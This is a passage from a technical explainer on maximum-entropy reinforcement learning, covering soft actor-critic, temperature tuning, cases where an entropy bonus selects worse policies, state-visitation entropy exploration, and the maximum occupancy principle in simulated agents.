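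Jhaveri and colleagues remove this bias by using two temperatures. They calculate soft values at one temperature and choose actions at a higher one, then lower both to zero so that the ratio of the first to the second also goes to zero. In the limit, the agent takes each door half the time. With a uniform reference, the limiting policy chooses evenly among all optimal actions in every state. It keeps variety among exactly tied actions without losing any return, but if one action has a return of 1.01 and another has a return of 1, it always chooses the first.

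### Soft actor-critic

Large problems have too many states for anyone to solve the soft Bellman equation exactly. Soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates the solution with neural networks. Most implementations follow the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe. Besides the temperature, it stores:

- a replay buffer of up to a million past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state;
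- an actor, the network that represents the policy;
- two critics, networks that estimate Q(s, a);
- two target critics, which are slow-moving copies of the critics.

For continuous actions such as motor commands, the actor outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. The program draws a number from the curve and squashes it into the permitted range.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of stored transitions, typically 256. To update the critics, it samples a fresh action a′ from the current policy in each next state and computes a target:

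y = r + γ [ min(Q̄₁(s′, a′), Q̄₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

where Q̄₁ and Q̄₂ are the target critics. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the target critics give 10 and 10.4, α is 0.2 and log π(a′|s′) is −1.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × (10 + 0.3) = 11.2, and both critics move their estimates for the stored state and action towards it. Taking the smaller estimate counters a bias towards overestimation, which arises because the actor seeks out actions that the critics overrate.

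The second update changes the actor to reduce the average of

α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a))

over the stored states, with actions sampled from the current policy. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the actor, this is α times the KL divergence from the actor's policy to the exponential-form policy. The algorithm then moves each target critic 0.5% of the way towards its critic. Because the targets need only single transitions and fresh actions, data that older policies collected remain usable.

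Haarnoja and colleagues list the ability of a policy to represent several near-optimal behaviours as an advantage of MaxEnt RL. The usual actor can do this only partly, because it is a bell curve with a single peak. If steering left and steering right around an obstacle are equally good, the exponential-form policy has two peaks, but the actor must favour one side or spread its probability across both. Flow policies, which generate an action through several steps, are more flexible, but *MIFLOW* (2026) notes that they have no simple formula for log π(a|s), which both updates need.

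### Tuning the temperature

Choosing α by hand is awkward because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged, but in MaxEnt RL it has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by ten. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the designer specify a minimum average entropy H̄ and have the algorithm maximise return subject to that limit. The temperature becomes the price of entropy, and the algorithm adjusts it to reduce

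α × (current policy entropy − H̄)

α falls when entropy is above the target and rises when entropy is below it. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, a target of 0.582 nats leads to α = 1. With rewards of 20 and 10, the same target would lead to α = 10 and the same policy.

The default target entropy is −1 for each dimension of the action, so a simulated running robot with six action dimensions has a target of −6. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. For an action between −1 and 1, a target of −1 is the entropy of a uniform distribution over 18% of the range. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) points out that the default can be impossible to reach. If an action is limited to the range −0.005 to 0.005, even a uniform policy has an entropy of −4.6 nats, which is below the target of −1, so α grows without limit.

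In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify two further weaknesses. The critics' targets shift whenever α changes, and α is tuned using only the entropy of single steps. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, has separate critics for reward and future entropy, and adjusts α until the entropy of whole trajectories meets a budget. Over five runs on a simulated humanoid, it reached an average return of 12,542, against 10,829 for the algorithm it extends and 9,336 for SAC. Part of this gain may come from allowing less randomness, because they set the humanoid's budget 20 times as negative as the default. With the default budget, DSAC-E still scored 8,640 on a simulated four-legged robot, against 7,086 for the algorithm it extends.

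### Soft actor-critic in current use

In 2018, SAC beat the leading alternatives on the harder simulated benchmarks and trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. According to *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026), it is still one of the most widely used algorithms in deep reinforcement learning. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues tested alternative critics in about 27,000 training runs on 14 tasks. The clearest improvement came from computing the critic's targets over several steps of stored trajectories, including the entropy terms, instead of over one step.

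Recent robotics work keeps the objective but changes the settings. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues trained humanoid robots to walk using FastSAC, a variant of SAC, on a single graphics card. They started α at 0.001 and averaged the two critics instead of taking the minimum. Automatic tuning consistently beat a fixed α. The best target entropy was 0 for walking and −½ per action dimension for imitating human motion, both higher than the 2018 default. FastSAC learnt to walk much faster than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for training robots in simulation. *FastDSAC* (2026) used another MaxEnt algorithm to train policies in simulation that then controlled a real humanoid. However, Zhang and colleagues observed in 2025 that most recent work on robot control still relied on PPO or similar methods.

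### Three readings of the entropy term

Researchers give different reasons for including entropy, and each implies a different way to choose α. Besides the three reasons below, some see entropy as protection against changes in rewards or dynamics.

The entropy bonus can be seen as an aid to exploration. Early in training, the agent's estimates are poor, and rewarding randomness keeps it from settling on a policy too soon. If so, α should be whatever makes training work best, and the designer can remove the randomness afterwards. Haarnoja and colleagues did this when they evaluated SAC using the mean of the policy's Gaussian instead of sampling from it. Removing the randomness doesn't undo every effect of the bonus, because the critics' estimates of each action's value already include future entropy.

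Some evidence suggests that entropy helps mainly through exploration. FastSAC slightly outperformed FastTD3, which adds noise to a deterministic policy, on several walking tasks. Seo and colleagues hypothesise that exploration explains the difference. On Atari games, *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that several alternative training objectives worked well without entropy terms in either the actor or the critic, so the bonus is replaceable in some settings.

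Automatic tuning doesn't fit this reading well, since it keeps a minimum level of randomness until training ends. Some designers also prevent the bonus from disappearing. For an underwater robot that follows pipelines, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control of a Six-DOF Pipeline-Tracking ROV* (2026) describes a target entropy of −1.8 and a lower bound of 0.018 on α.

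**Penalties for control or information processing.** The control theorist Emanuel Todorov studied problems in which the controller directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that the objective in these problems penalises the KL divergence between the chosen probabilities and the passive dynamics, which describe how the system would behave if left alone. For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the passive dynamics describe how the cart and pole would move without a motor, and the penalty represents energy.

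Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, apply the same mathematics to thinking. They assume that the cost of changing one's state of knowledge depends only on probabilities, is higher for less probable events and adds up over successive changes. It follows that the cost is proportional to −log p. A decision-maker starts with habitual choice probabilities p⁰ and incurs a cost for changing them, which leads to the exponential form, with α as the cost per unit of information. The decision-maker picks the best action if thinking has no cost, and follows its habits if it has no resources for thinking.

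They also interpret 1/α as a number of samples. Suppose the agent can only draw actions at random, compare them and keep the best. For rewards of 2 and 1, two draws find the better action with probability 0.75, close to the 0.731 at α = 1. Fourteen draws find it with probability 0.99994, close to the result at α = 0.1. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, each draw carries a penalty of 0.02 and it is best to stop after 35. On this reading, α should reflect the resources the agent actually uses to compute or act. Randomness then has no value in itself, and an agent with a faster computer should be less random.

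**Planning as probabilistic inference.** Levine introduces an imaginary event for each step, "this step was optimal", and gives it the probability exp(r/α). Rewards must not be positive for this to be a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them ensures that. The agent then asks which actions it would infer if it learnt that every step had been optimal. In a deterministic environment, with all actions equally likely beforehand, the probability of a path is proportional to

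exp(total reward / α)

and the inferred policy is exactly the MaxEnt policy. In the example with the two rooms, 11 paths pay 1 and, at α = 0.1, each has a probability of almost 1/11. Ten of them go through the first door, which is why the agent takes that door 10 times out of 11.

In a random environment, plain inference overvalues unlikely rewards. When α = 1, it values a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of nothing at log(0.01e¹⁰ + 0.99) = 5.4, although the average is 0.1. Learning that everything went well is evidence that the gamble paid off, so the agent reasons as if it could influence its luck. Levine fixes this by letting inference change the action probabilities but not the environment's, which restores the soft Bellman equation. He concedes that this departs somewhat from the convenient framework of plain inference.

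On the inference reading, α is part of the reward's meaning because it sets how much less likely a path is to be optimal for each unit of reward it loses. Levine notes that a separate temperature adds no generality because the designer can divide the rewards by α. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) argues that this framework clearly falls short as an account of reinforcement learning, where the system to be controlled is unknown, because inferring good actions in a known environment is a different task from inferring what the environment is like.

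### Whether this is still reward maximisation

Because entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), the bonus is equivalent to adding −α log π(a|s) to the reward for each action. Unlike an ordinary reward, this added reward depends on the policy, and it is larger for actions the policy takes less often. With two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1, and α = 1, the optimal policy takes the better action 73.1% of the time. The added reward is then 0.313 for the better action and 1.313 for the other, so both total 2.313. If these totals were a fixed reward function, always taking either action would do as well as the mixture.

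No fixed reward can make a random policy the only optimum. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) describes the penalised objective as a linear reward term combined with a convex penalty, both expressed in terms of the expected visits to each state and action. Because of the penalty's curvature, a mixture of policies can be better than any policy in it, which violates the independence axiom.

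Redefining the actions can avoid this conclusion. In Todorov's problems, the agent's action is itself a probability distribution. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) writes the reward as

R(s) − λ KL(a‖P)

where a is the chosen distribution over next states, P is the passive dynamics and λ plays the part of α. This is a fixed function of state and action, and an optimal policy is deterministic because it always chooses the same distribution in a given state. As with the robot that tosses a physical coin, reward maximisation survives because the randomness has moved out of the policy.

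How far MaxEnt RL departs from reward maximisation depends partly on why the designer includes the entropy bonus. If the bonus is an aid to exploration, the goal is still return. If it stands for energy or computing time, the agent maximises return minus the resources it uses. Entropy is valued for its own sake only if the designer wants randomness in the finished policy, and α then sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth.

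The entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, not for alternating between actions or visiting more states. It also does not address the second objection to reward maximisation. In an MDP with fixed rules, the MaxEnt solution is a single policy that stays the same over time, so learning still has an end point.

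## When an entropy bonus selects the worse policy

In the example with two rooms, the entropy bonus drew the agent towards the room with more good boxes without reducing its reward. The bonus does harm when the states that leave the agent the most freedom give less reward. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss of reward can be large and remains after training has fully converged.

### A toy example

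The agent acts twice, each time choosing a number between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. From the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other number earns −20. From the bad state, every number earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and α = 1.

A reward maximiser goes to the good state and then picks a number in the narrow band. To find what a MaxEnt agent does, we need the soft values of the two states. With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum in the formula for soft value, so each reward counts in proportion to the width of the range of actions that earns it. With the final reward discounted once, the soft values are

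V(good) = log(0.2 e^0.99 + 1.8 e^−19.8) = −0.62

V(bad) = log(2 e^−0.99) = −0.30

The bad state has the higher soft value. An agent that chooses uniformly over the narrow band has an entropy of log 0.2 = −1.61 nats, while one that chooses uniformly over the whole range has log 2 = 0.69 nats. This difference of 2.30 nats outweighs the 1.98 difference in discounted reward.

The agent avoids the good state because success there requires precision. The penalty of −20 contributes almost nothing to this choice, because the optimal MaxEnt policy would miss the band there less than once in 100 million attempts.

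At lower temperatures the preference reverses. Ignoring the negligible −20 term, the good state has the higher soft value when

0.99 + α log 0.2 > −0.99 + α log 2

which means α < 1.98 / log 10 ≈ 0.86.

| α | Soft value of good state | Soft value of bad state | Probability of choosing good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.23 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.86 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0.50 |
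| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.85 | 0.999 |

At α = 1, the exact optimum still visits the good state 42% of the time and earns an average final reward of −0.16. SAC did worse because its single-peaked actor cannot easily divide its probability between two regions, and the peak settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learnt to go to the good state.

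A lower temperature reduces the problem in this example but does not eliminate it. At α = 0.2, the agent still prefers the bad state if its reward is at least 0.54, even though the good state's reward is 1.

### Building a trap into any environment

With a finite number of actions n, the entropy bonus can reduce the optimal policy's return by at most α log n / (1 − γ), the largest total bonus a policy can receive. The optimal MaxEnt policy must score at least as well on the combined objective as the best deterministic policy, whose entropy is zero, so the return it loses cannot exceed the bonus it receives. With three actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.1.

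Continuous actions have no such limit, because the entropy of a precise policy can be arbitrarily negative. Zhang and colleagues exploit this in a construction that they call the entropic bifurcation extension:

1. Choose a state s. Before each state s′ that can follow it, insert a new waypoint. Actions at s now lead to the waypoints with the probabilities that they previously had of leading to the states behind them.
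2. Divide the actions at each waypoint into two intervals. An action in the first interval leads on to s′, and an action in the second ends the episode with a poor reward.
3. Pay the agent (1 − γ)V(s′) for continuing, where V(s′) is the ordinary value of s′. The extra step discounts that value to γV(s′), and the payment makes up the difference. A return maximiser therefore values the waypoint exactly as it valued s′.
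4. Adjust the widths of the two intervals, w₁ and w₂, and the reward for ending the episode.

If Q₁ and Q₂ are the soft values of continuing and ending, the waypoint's soft value is

α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α))

and the designer can give it any value by changing the widths. To make some policy π optimal at s, the designer chooses the waypoints so that Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v, where v is the soft value that s had before. The exponential-form policy is then π. Because s keeps its old soft value, the optimal policy in every other original state stays the same.

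Suppose that α = 1 and that two equally wide ranges of actions at s lead to separate waypoints, one on the way to X, worth 10, and the other on the way to Y, worth 0. The actions that continue to X occupy an interval e^−12 wide, or about 0.000006, while those that continue to Y occupy an interval 1 wide. Any other action at a waypoint ends the episode with a large negative reward. Without discounting, the waypoints have soft values of −2 and 0, so the MaxEnt agent is about seven times as likely to head for Y as for X. A return maximiser still heads for X and chooses an action in the tiny interval.

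The theorem shows that the optimal MaxEnt policy at s can be made to follow any distribution over actions. When the construction is applied at every state, that policy can have the same return as the worst policy in the original environment, while the best achievable return stays the same. The proof involves no learning algorithm, neural network or exploration. It concerns the policy that maximises the objective, so longer training would only bring the agent closer to the bad policy.

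If two actions earn the same reward and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, they also share the same waypoints, so no choice of widths can make the agent prefer one to the other. This limit of the construction is not clear from the theorem's wording. The designer also knows α before building the trap. But Jhaveri and colleagues proved that in a fixed finite environment, lowering α far enough brings the policy back towards the highest return. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee at a given temperature, but it does not establish how common such traps are in practice.

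### Where soft actor-critic loses and where it wins

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with α fixed at 0.2, and PPO on simulated control tasks, using five random seeds. PPO did better on three tasks with complex dynamics: steering a wheeled vehicle along a curved track at high speed, flying a quadrotor along a line, and walking with a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC learnt well when the quadrotor's dynamics were simplified so that the agent controlled only thrust and pitch. It always failed when it had to control all four rotors separately, although PPO could succeed.

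To find out why, they trained extra critics on SAC's own data without the entropy terms. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the extra critics gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered back and braked, as PPO had learnt to do. SAC's usual critics favoured an action that took the vehicle further off course. SAC had therefore collected enough data to identify a better action, but the entropy terms obscured it.

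The same distortion helped on the three tasks that SAC won: Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing up and balance; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and Obstacle2D, where a wall stands between the agent and its goal. In Obstacle2D, moving closer to the goal brought PPO reward, so it got stuck in front of the wall and its actions became less and less random. SAC's entropy terms raised the value of actions towards the ends of the wall, and SAC found the way round. In a review of the wider literature, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) also concludes that the same entropy term can help in one setting and harm in another.

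SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. A second experiment comes closer to isolating it. In each state, the program sampled several actions and compared the critics' estimates with and without future entropy. Where the two sets of estimates differed too much, it trained the actor on the estimates without entropy. The table gives average returns and standard deviations.

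| Task | SAC, α = 0.2 | SAC, automatic α | SAC with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Switching roughly halved the quadrotor's losses and made its results much more consistent. The vehicle also improved, but only by about as much as its results varied between runs, so this is weaker evidence. Switching also kept most of SAC's advantage on the tasks where entropy had helped. Zhang and colleagues do not propose switching as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of estimates properly becomes unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

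### The bonus depends on how actions are measured

In the toy example, the width of the successful band matters only relative to the full range of actions. Changing that range shifts the temperature at which the preference reverses, even when the rewards and the successful actions stay the same. If the designer widens the range to between −10 and 10, and none of the added actions succeeds, the temperature falls from 0.86 to 0.43. If the designer instead narrows the range to between −0.2 and 0.2, it rises to about 2.9.

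Changing the units also changes the entropy. If an action is a distance, recording it in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the width of every action distribution by 100 and adds log 100 = 4.6 nats to the entropy of each decision. This often doesn't affect the policy, because SAC's policy depends only on differences between the values of actions, as Kleuker and colleagues note, and adding the same amount to every value leaves those differences unchanged. It does affect the policy when actions change how long an episode lasts, because the agent collects the bonus at every step until the episode ends.

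Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, show this problem in a chain of five places, where each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the far end. Actions range from −1 to 1, so a uniformly random action has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which adds 0.14 to the reward at a temperature of α = 0.2. The agent therefore gains a net 0.09 a step by never finishing, and SAC with this fixed temperature hardly made any progress. If actions ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, the entropy would be −1.61 nats and would reduce the reward by a further 0.32 a step, so the agent would do better to finish sooner. On a simulated two-legged robot, Yu and colleagues found that SAC had learnt to do the splits and stay there, which prolonged the episode and collected more entropy bonuses.

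Other conversions stretch some parts of the range more than others. A rotor's thrust grows with the square of its speed. On a scale from 0 to 1, choosing speeds evenly between 0 and 0.1 gives the same entropy as choosing them evenly between 0.9 and 1, because the two bands are equally wide. Measured as thrust, the bands are 0.01 and 0.19 wide, so choosing thrust evenly within the faster band gives 2.9 nats more entropy. If two manoeuvres require these bands, an agent rewarded for entropy would strongly prefer the faster one when entropy is measured over thrust, but would have no preference when it is measured over speed.

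The choice of where to measure entropy is often easy to miss in the code. Many PPO programs draw an unbounded number from a bell curve, squash or clip it into the permitted range, and compute the entropy of the number before this conversion. Widening the curve then always raises the bonus, even when the actions pile up at the two limits. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a walking model with 80 simulated muscles. With entropy measured before squashing, 71% of muscle commands fell within 5% of a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus and 19% with entropy measured after squashing, as in SAC.

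Rotations create a similar problem. A policy can output four numbers, which the program rescales to represent a rotation. Raising the average of one of them makes the rotations more alike but doesn't change the bonus, because the usual entropy formula depends only on the spread of the four numbers. *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent can therefore get the full bonus while behaving much less randomly.

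### Replies and remedies

Avoiding states that require precision can be sensible if the agent's actions go wrong often enough. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) explains how entropy steers agents away from states where few actions are safe, which makes them more robust to disturbances. It also notes that too high a temperature can prevent an agent from completing a task if the only route is risky. In the toy example, the bad state would be better on average if disturbances pushed the second action out of the band more than 9.5% of the time, but the bonus makes the agent avoid the good state even when there are no disturbances.

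Another reply is that SAC performed worse because it was poorly implemented. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) adapted SAC to train legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They set action limits from the robots' joints, stopped treating time limits as failures and computed the critics' targets over several steps. SAC then matched PPO on seven robots, using rewards designed for PPO, and surpassed it on humanoids. SAC's earlier results are therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in its objective, although the tests did not include Zhang and colleagues' vehicle or quadrotor. Sabatini and colleagues also started α at only 0.001 and acknowledge that entropy-driven exploration does not help on every task.

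Designers can also require less entropy in tasks where they expect precision to matter. Zhan and colleagues lowered the entropy budget for the humanoid and a two-legged walker because overly random actions make these robots fall. This approach requires the designer to know in advance which tasks need precision.

Yu and colleagues recommend a simpler change, which keeps the bonus when updating the actor but removes future entropy from the critics' estimates. In the toy example at α = 1, this raises the probability of choosing the good state from 0.42 to 0.88. Across a large set of control tasks, the change gave comparable or better performance and robustness. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) similarly reports that combining entropy in the actor with the same level of exploration in every state generally works well and is easier to tune.

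Removing future entropy from the critics also changes the objective. The agent still randomises among actions of similar value, but it no longer seeks out states because they will offer more choice later. This is no loss if the designer only wanted exploration, but it defeats the purpose of the bonus if the designer valued future variety in itself.

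## Maximising the variety of future states and actions in place of reward

A bolder response to the first objection is to replace the reward with entropy, rather than add an entropy bonus to it. The agent can maximise the entropy of the states it visits or of its whole future path of actions and states, and these two goals can lead to very different behaviour.

### Spreading visits over states

An agent without rewards could aim to visit all states as evenly as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do this efficiently. Its main example objective is state-visitation entropy, H(d) = −Σₛ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state s.

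An agent that always goes to room A, or always to room B, has zero entropy over the rooms it visits, while one that goes to each half the time has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. No fixed reward can rank the even split above both of the others, because expected return is linear in the visits and the even split would receive the average of their returns. To favour the even split, an objective has to make the value of another visit to a room depend on how often the agent already goes there.

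State-visitation entropy is a concave function of the distribution of visits, so if the environment is fully known, finding the best distribution is a convex problem in which every local maximum is a global maximum. But the entropy is not concave in the action probabilities, which are what a neural network represents. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example of the following kind. An agent takes two steps, each left or right, and ends up on the left, in the middle or on the right. One policy starts left with probability ⅓ and then goes left again. Otherwise it starts right, then goes left or right with equal probability. This policy and its mirror image each reach all three places with probability ⅓. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a policy that reaches the three places with probabilities ⅜, ¼ and ⅜, which is a less even distribution than either original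 policy produces.

Their algorithm avoids this problem by keeping a collection of policies. At the start of each run the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it throughout, so the collection's visits are exactly the weighted average of its members' visits. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the share of time d(s) that the current collection spends in each state.
2. Give each state a temporary reward equal to the slope of the entropy, −log d(s) − 1, which is higher for rarely visited states.
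3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for this reward.
4. Add that policy to the collection with a small weight, and scale down the others.

If a collection of policies spends 80%, 15% and 5% of its time in three rooms, the reward −log d(s) is 0.22, 1.90 and 3.00 in those rooms. The next policy goes to the third room and stays there, because the reward is highest there. Adding this policy to the collection with a weight of 0.1 changes the shares to 72%, 13.5% and 14.5%, and raises the entropy from 0.61 to 0.79 nats. The second room now has the highest reward, so the following policy goes there. Each new policy is an ordinary reward maximiser with no variety of its own, so the collection's variety comes from changing the reward and keeping the old policies.

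The number of rounds that guarantees a result within ε nats of the best grows roughly in proportion to the number of states divided by ε². This guarantee is very conservative. For 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 260 million rounds, but entropy rose within far fewer in small experiments with a car in a valley, a pendulum and a simulated four-legged robot. As its collection of policies grew, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. These experiments used a related objective, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the distribution of the agent's visits, which penalises rarely visited states more heavily than entropy does.

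A single policy is enough to reach the optimum. If any way of behaving visits state s with frequency d(s) and takes action a there with frequency d(s, a), the policy that chooses a in s with probability d(s, a)/d(s) produces the same frequencies. A single random policy can therefore score higher than every deterministic one under this objective, which never happens with expected return. That policy is also fixed, so the search still has an end point.

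### Spreading visits from every point onwards

The collection in the three-room example spreads its visits only on average. Once the agent has drawn a policy, it may spend the whole run in one room. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, instead reward the agent at every step for the variety of what comes next. For an agent that takes action a in state s, the share of future time spent in state x is

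d(x|s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Pr(sₜ₊ₖ = x | sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

with k running from 1 upwards. The reward for the step is minus the KL divergence from this distribution, or from one for selected features such as the agent's position, to a target that the designer chooses. With a uniform target, the agent earns most where its future is most evenly spread.

A neural network can learn these future shares from stored data. To make a training example, the program draws a random delay, with longer delays less likely. If the delay falls within the stored stretch of experience, the program uses the state the agent reached at that point. Otherwise, it uses the network to predict a state from the end of that stretch. The network can therefore keep learning from old experience after the policy changes, whereas many earlier methods needed new runs after almost every change.

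Bolland and colleagues tested the method on grids with walls, narrow gaps and a goal that gave a reward of 1. When they trained policies without that reward, a competing method that counted visits from the start of the run usually had the highest state-visitation entropy. The new method came close behind, and soft actor-critic did poorly. Yet the new method's exploration policies reached the goal more often and got significantly higher returns. Discounting from the start of a run gives little weight to late visits, but the agent may not reach the goal until late. When the researchers added the goal's reward, the new method did at least as well as soft actor-critic in every environment. On larger grids with one small gap in a wall, soft actor-critic mostly failed to find the goal.

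### The maximum occupancy principle

In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which it can follow the widest variety of paths within a set time. In one simulation, the force swung a pole upright on a moving cart and held it there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues object that agents driven this way tend to stay near such states once they reach them, without varying their behaviour.

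The maximum occupancy principle, which they propose instead, adds up variety along the path. An agent that merely could do many things gains nothing unless it does them. The principle starts from how much an agent gains by making a transition of probability p. The gain C(p) must meet four conditions:

- it depends only on p;
- it is larger for less probable transitions;
- its slope changes continuously;
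- the expected gain from a path of two steps equals the sum of the expected gains from each step.

Only C(p) = −k log p, with k positive, meets all four. To see why, consider two transitions that are both certain. Together they form one certain path, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1), which means that C(1) = 0. Next, imagine that the agent reaches a junction with probability t and then takes one of n exits with equal probability. Additivity requires

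C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)

Differentiating this with respect to t, and using the continuity of the slope, shows that p times the slope of C is the same for every p. Only a logarithm has this property. Averaging −log p over all possible paths gives path entropy.

The first condition is restrictive because, if only probability matters, two paths that differ by a twitch of a finger count as differing as much as two that end in different cities. The theorem shows that entropy is the right measure if we accept this condition, but it doesn't justify the condition itself.

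The probability of a transition is the probability of the action times that of the next state, so the four conditions give both sources of variety equal weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then go beyond the theorem and weight them separately. An agent gains

−α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s, a)

at each step, where α is positive and β is zero or more. Most of their simulations set α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only the variety of actions. In a deterministic environment β makes no difference, but in a random one this choice departs from the measure that the theorem singles out.

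The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( [β H(s′|s, a) + γ E V(s′)] / α )

where H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. This is the soft Bellman equation with the environment's randomness, weighted by β, in the place of reward. The best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has one solution and that repeatedly applying it leads there from any starting guess. Multiplying α and β by the same number leaves the policy unchanged.

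### How survival emerges

In this model, a dead agent's only action is to stay dead. Its choices and next state have no entropy, so the value of death is zero. Every living state from which the agent can keep choosing has a positive value, and the agent avoids death because it would gain no more entropy afterwards.

How strongly the agent avoids death depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose an agent has nine actions, eight of which leave it where it is and one of which kills it, with α = 1 and β = 0. At γ = 0, the agent ignores the future and takes the deadly action one time in nine. At γ = 0.5, the probability falls to 1.5%. At γ = 0.99, the value of being alive is about 208 nats and the probability is e^−208, which is effectively zero.

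The same calculation explains why an agent that maximises entropy sometimes acts with almost no randomness. If a hungry agent will die unless it goes straight to its food, only that action leads to a long future of varied choices, so the agent chooses it with probability close to one.

### What the simulated agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their agent with a reward maximiser that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. To vary the reward maximiser's behaviour, they usually made it take a random action with a fixed probability, chosen so that both agents survived for about the same time.

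In the first test, both agents moved around four rooms of 25 squares each, with food in one corner of every room. Each step used one unit of energy out of a maximum of 100, and food restored a set amount. Over 50,000 steps, the entropy maximiser visited every square in all four rooms, except when food was least nourishing. When nearly out of energy, it headed for food, with little or no variation in its actions. The reward maximiser stayed near one food source most of the time, although 45% of its decisions were random. A third agent, which moved purely at random, starved early.

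In the second test, a mouse shared an arena with a cat, an obstacle, food in one corner and a home that the cat could not enter. The mouse often lured the cat round the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The entropy-maximising mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while up to 90% of the reward-maximising mouse's circuits were clockwise. The entropy-maximising mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but when it was close to starving, it went for the food despite the risk of being caught.

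In a cart-pole task where the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees, the entropy maximiser swung the pole from side to side and used the whole track. The reward maximiser kept the pole close to upright, the safest position. Its movements remained far less varied even when random actions were added to match the two agents' lifetimes.

The largest test used a simulated four-legged robot and soft actor-critic with every reward set to zero. The robot learnt to stay up, walk, jump and spin, and it travelled much further than a robot rewarded for survival, whose most common speed was close to zero. The researchers then added an energy store that started at 200 units and lost one per step, with food some distance away. The entropy maximiser went directly to the food, generally sooner than the reward maximiser, and wandered off after eating. One of the five reward maximisers often failed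 to reach the food, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

These results show that entropy maximisation can produce variety without sacrificing survival. They are weaker evidence about reward maximisation in general, because the comparison used only one reward and one crude source of randomness. An agent that takes random actions at a fixed rate is as likely to do so next to the cat as when it is safe at home, whereas the entropy maximiser acts randomly when mistakes do little harm.

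### Whether reward has really gone

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as one that depends on neither the policy nor the environment's transition probabilities. By that definition, their agent has none. They acknowledge in the supplement that, when β = 0, their objective is identical to MaxEnt RL's with every reward set to zero.

The entropy objective still rewards survival. If a living agent always has n actions, its policy entropy is log n minus its KL divergence from uniform. The agent therefore receives log n for every step it stays alive, minus a penalty for choosing less than uniformly, and nothing after death. The log n term is the comparison agent's survival reward multiplied by a constant. This equivalence is exact on the cart, where a living agent always has five forces to choose from and a dead one has none. Both agents have the goal of staying alive, but they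 become random in different ways.

Whether the agent tries to survive thus depends on how the designer describes death. If a fallen cart still had five commands that did nothing, death would have the same value as the best possible life, and the agent would act at random. In a similar case in the supplement, an agent that only minimises its KL divergence from a uniform policy incurs no penalty when dead, so it behaves like a random walker and soon dies.

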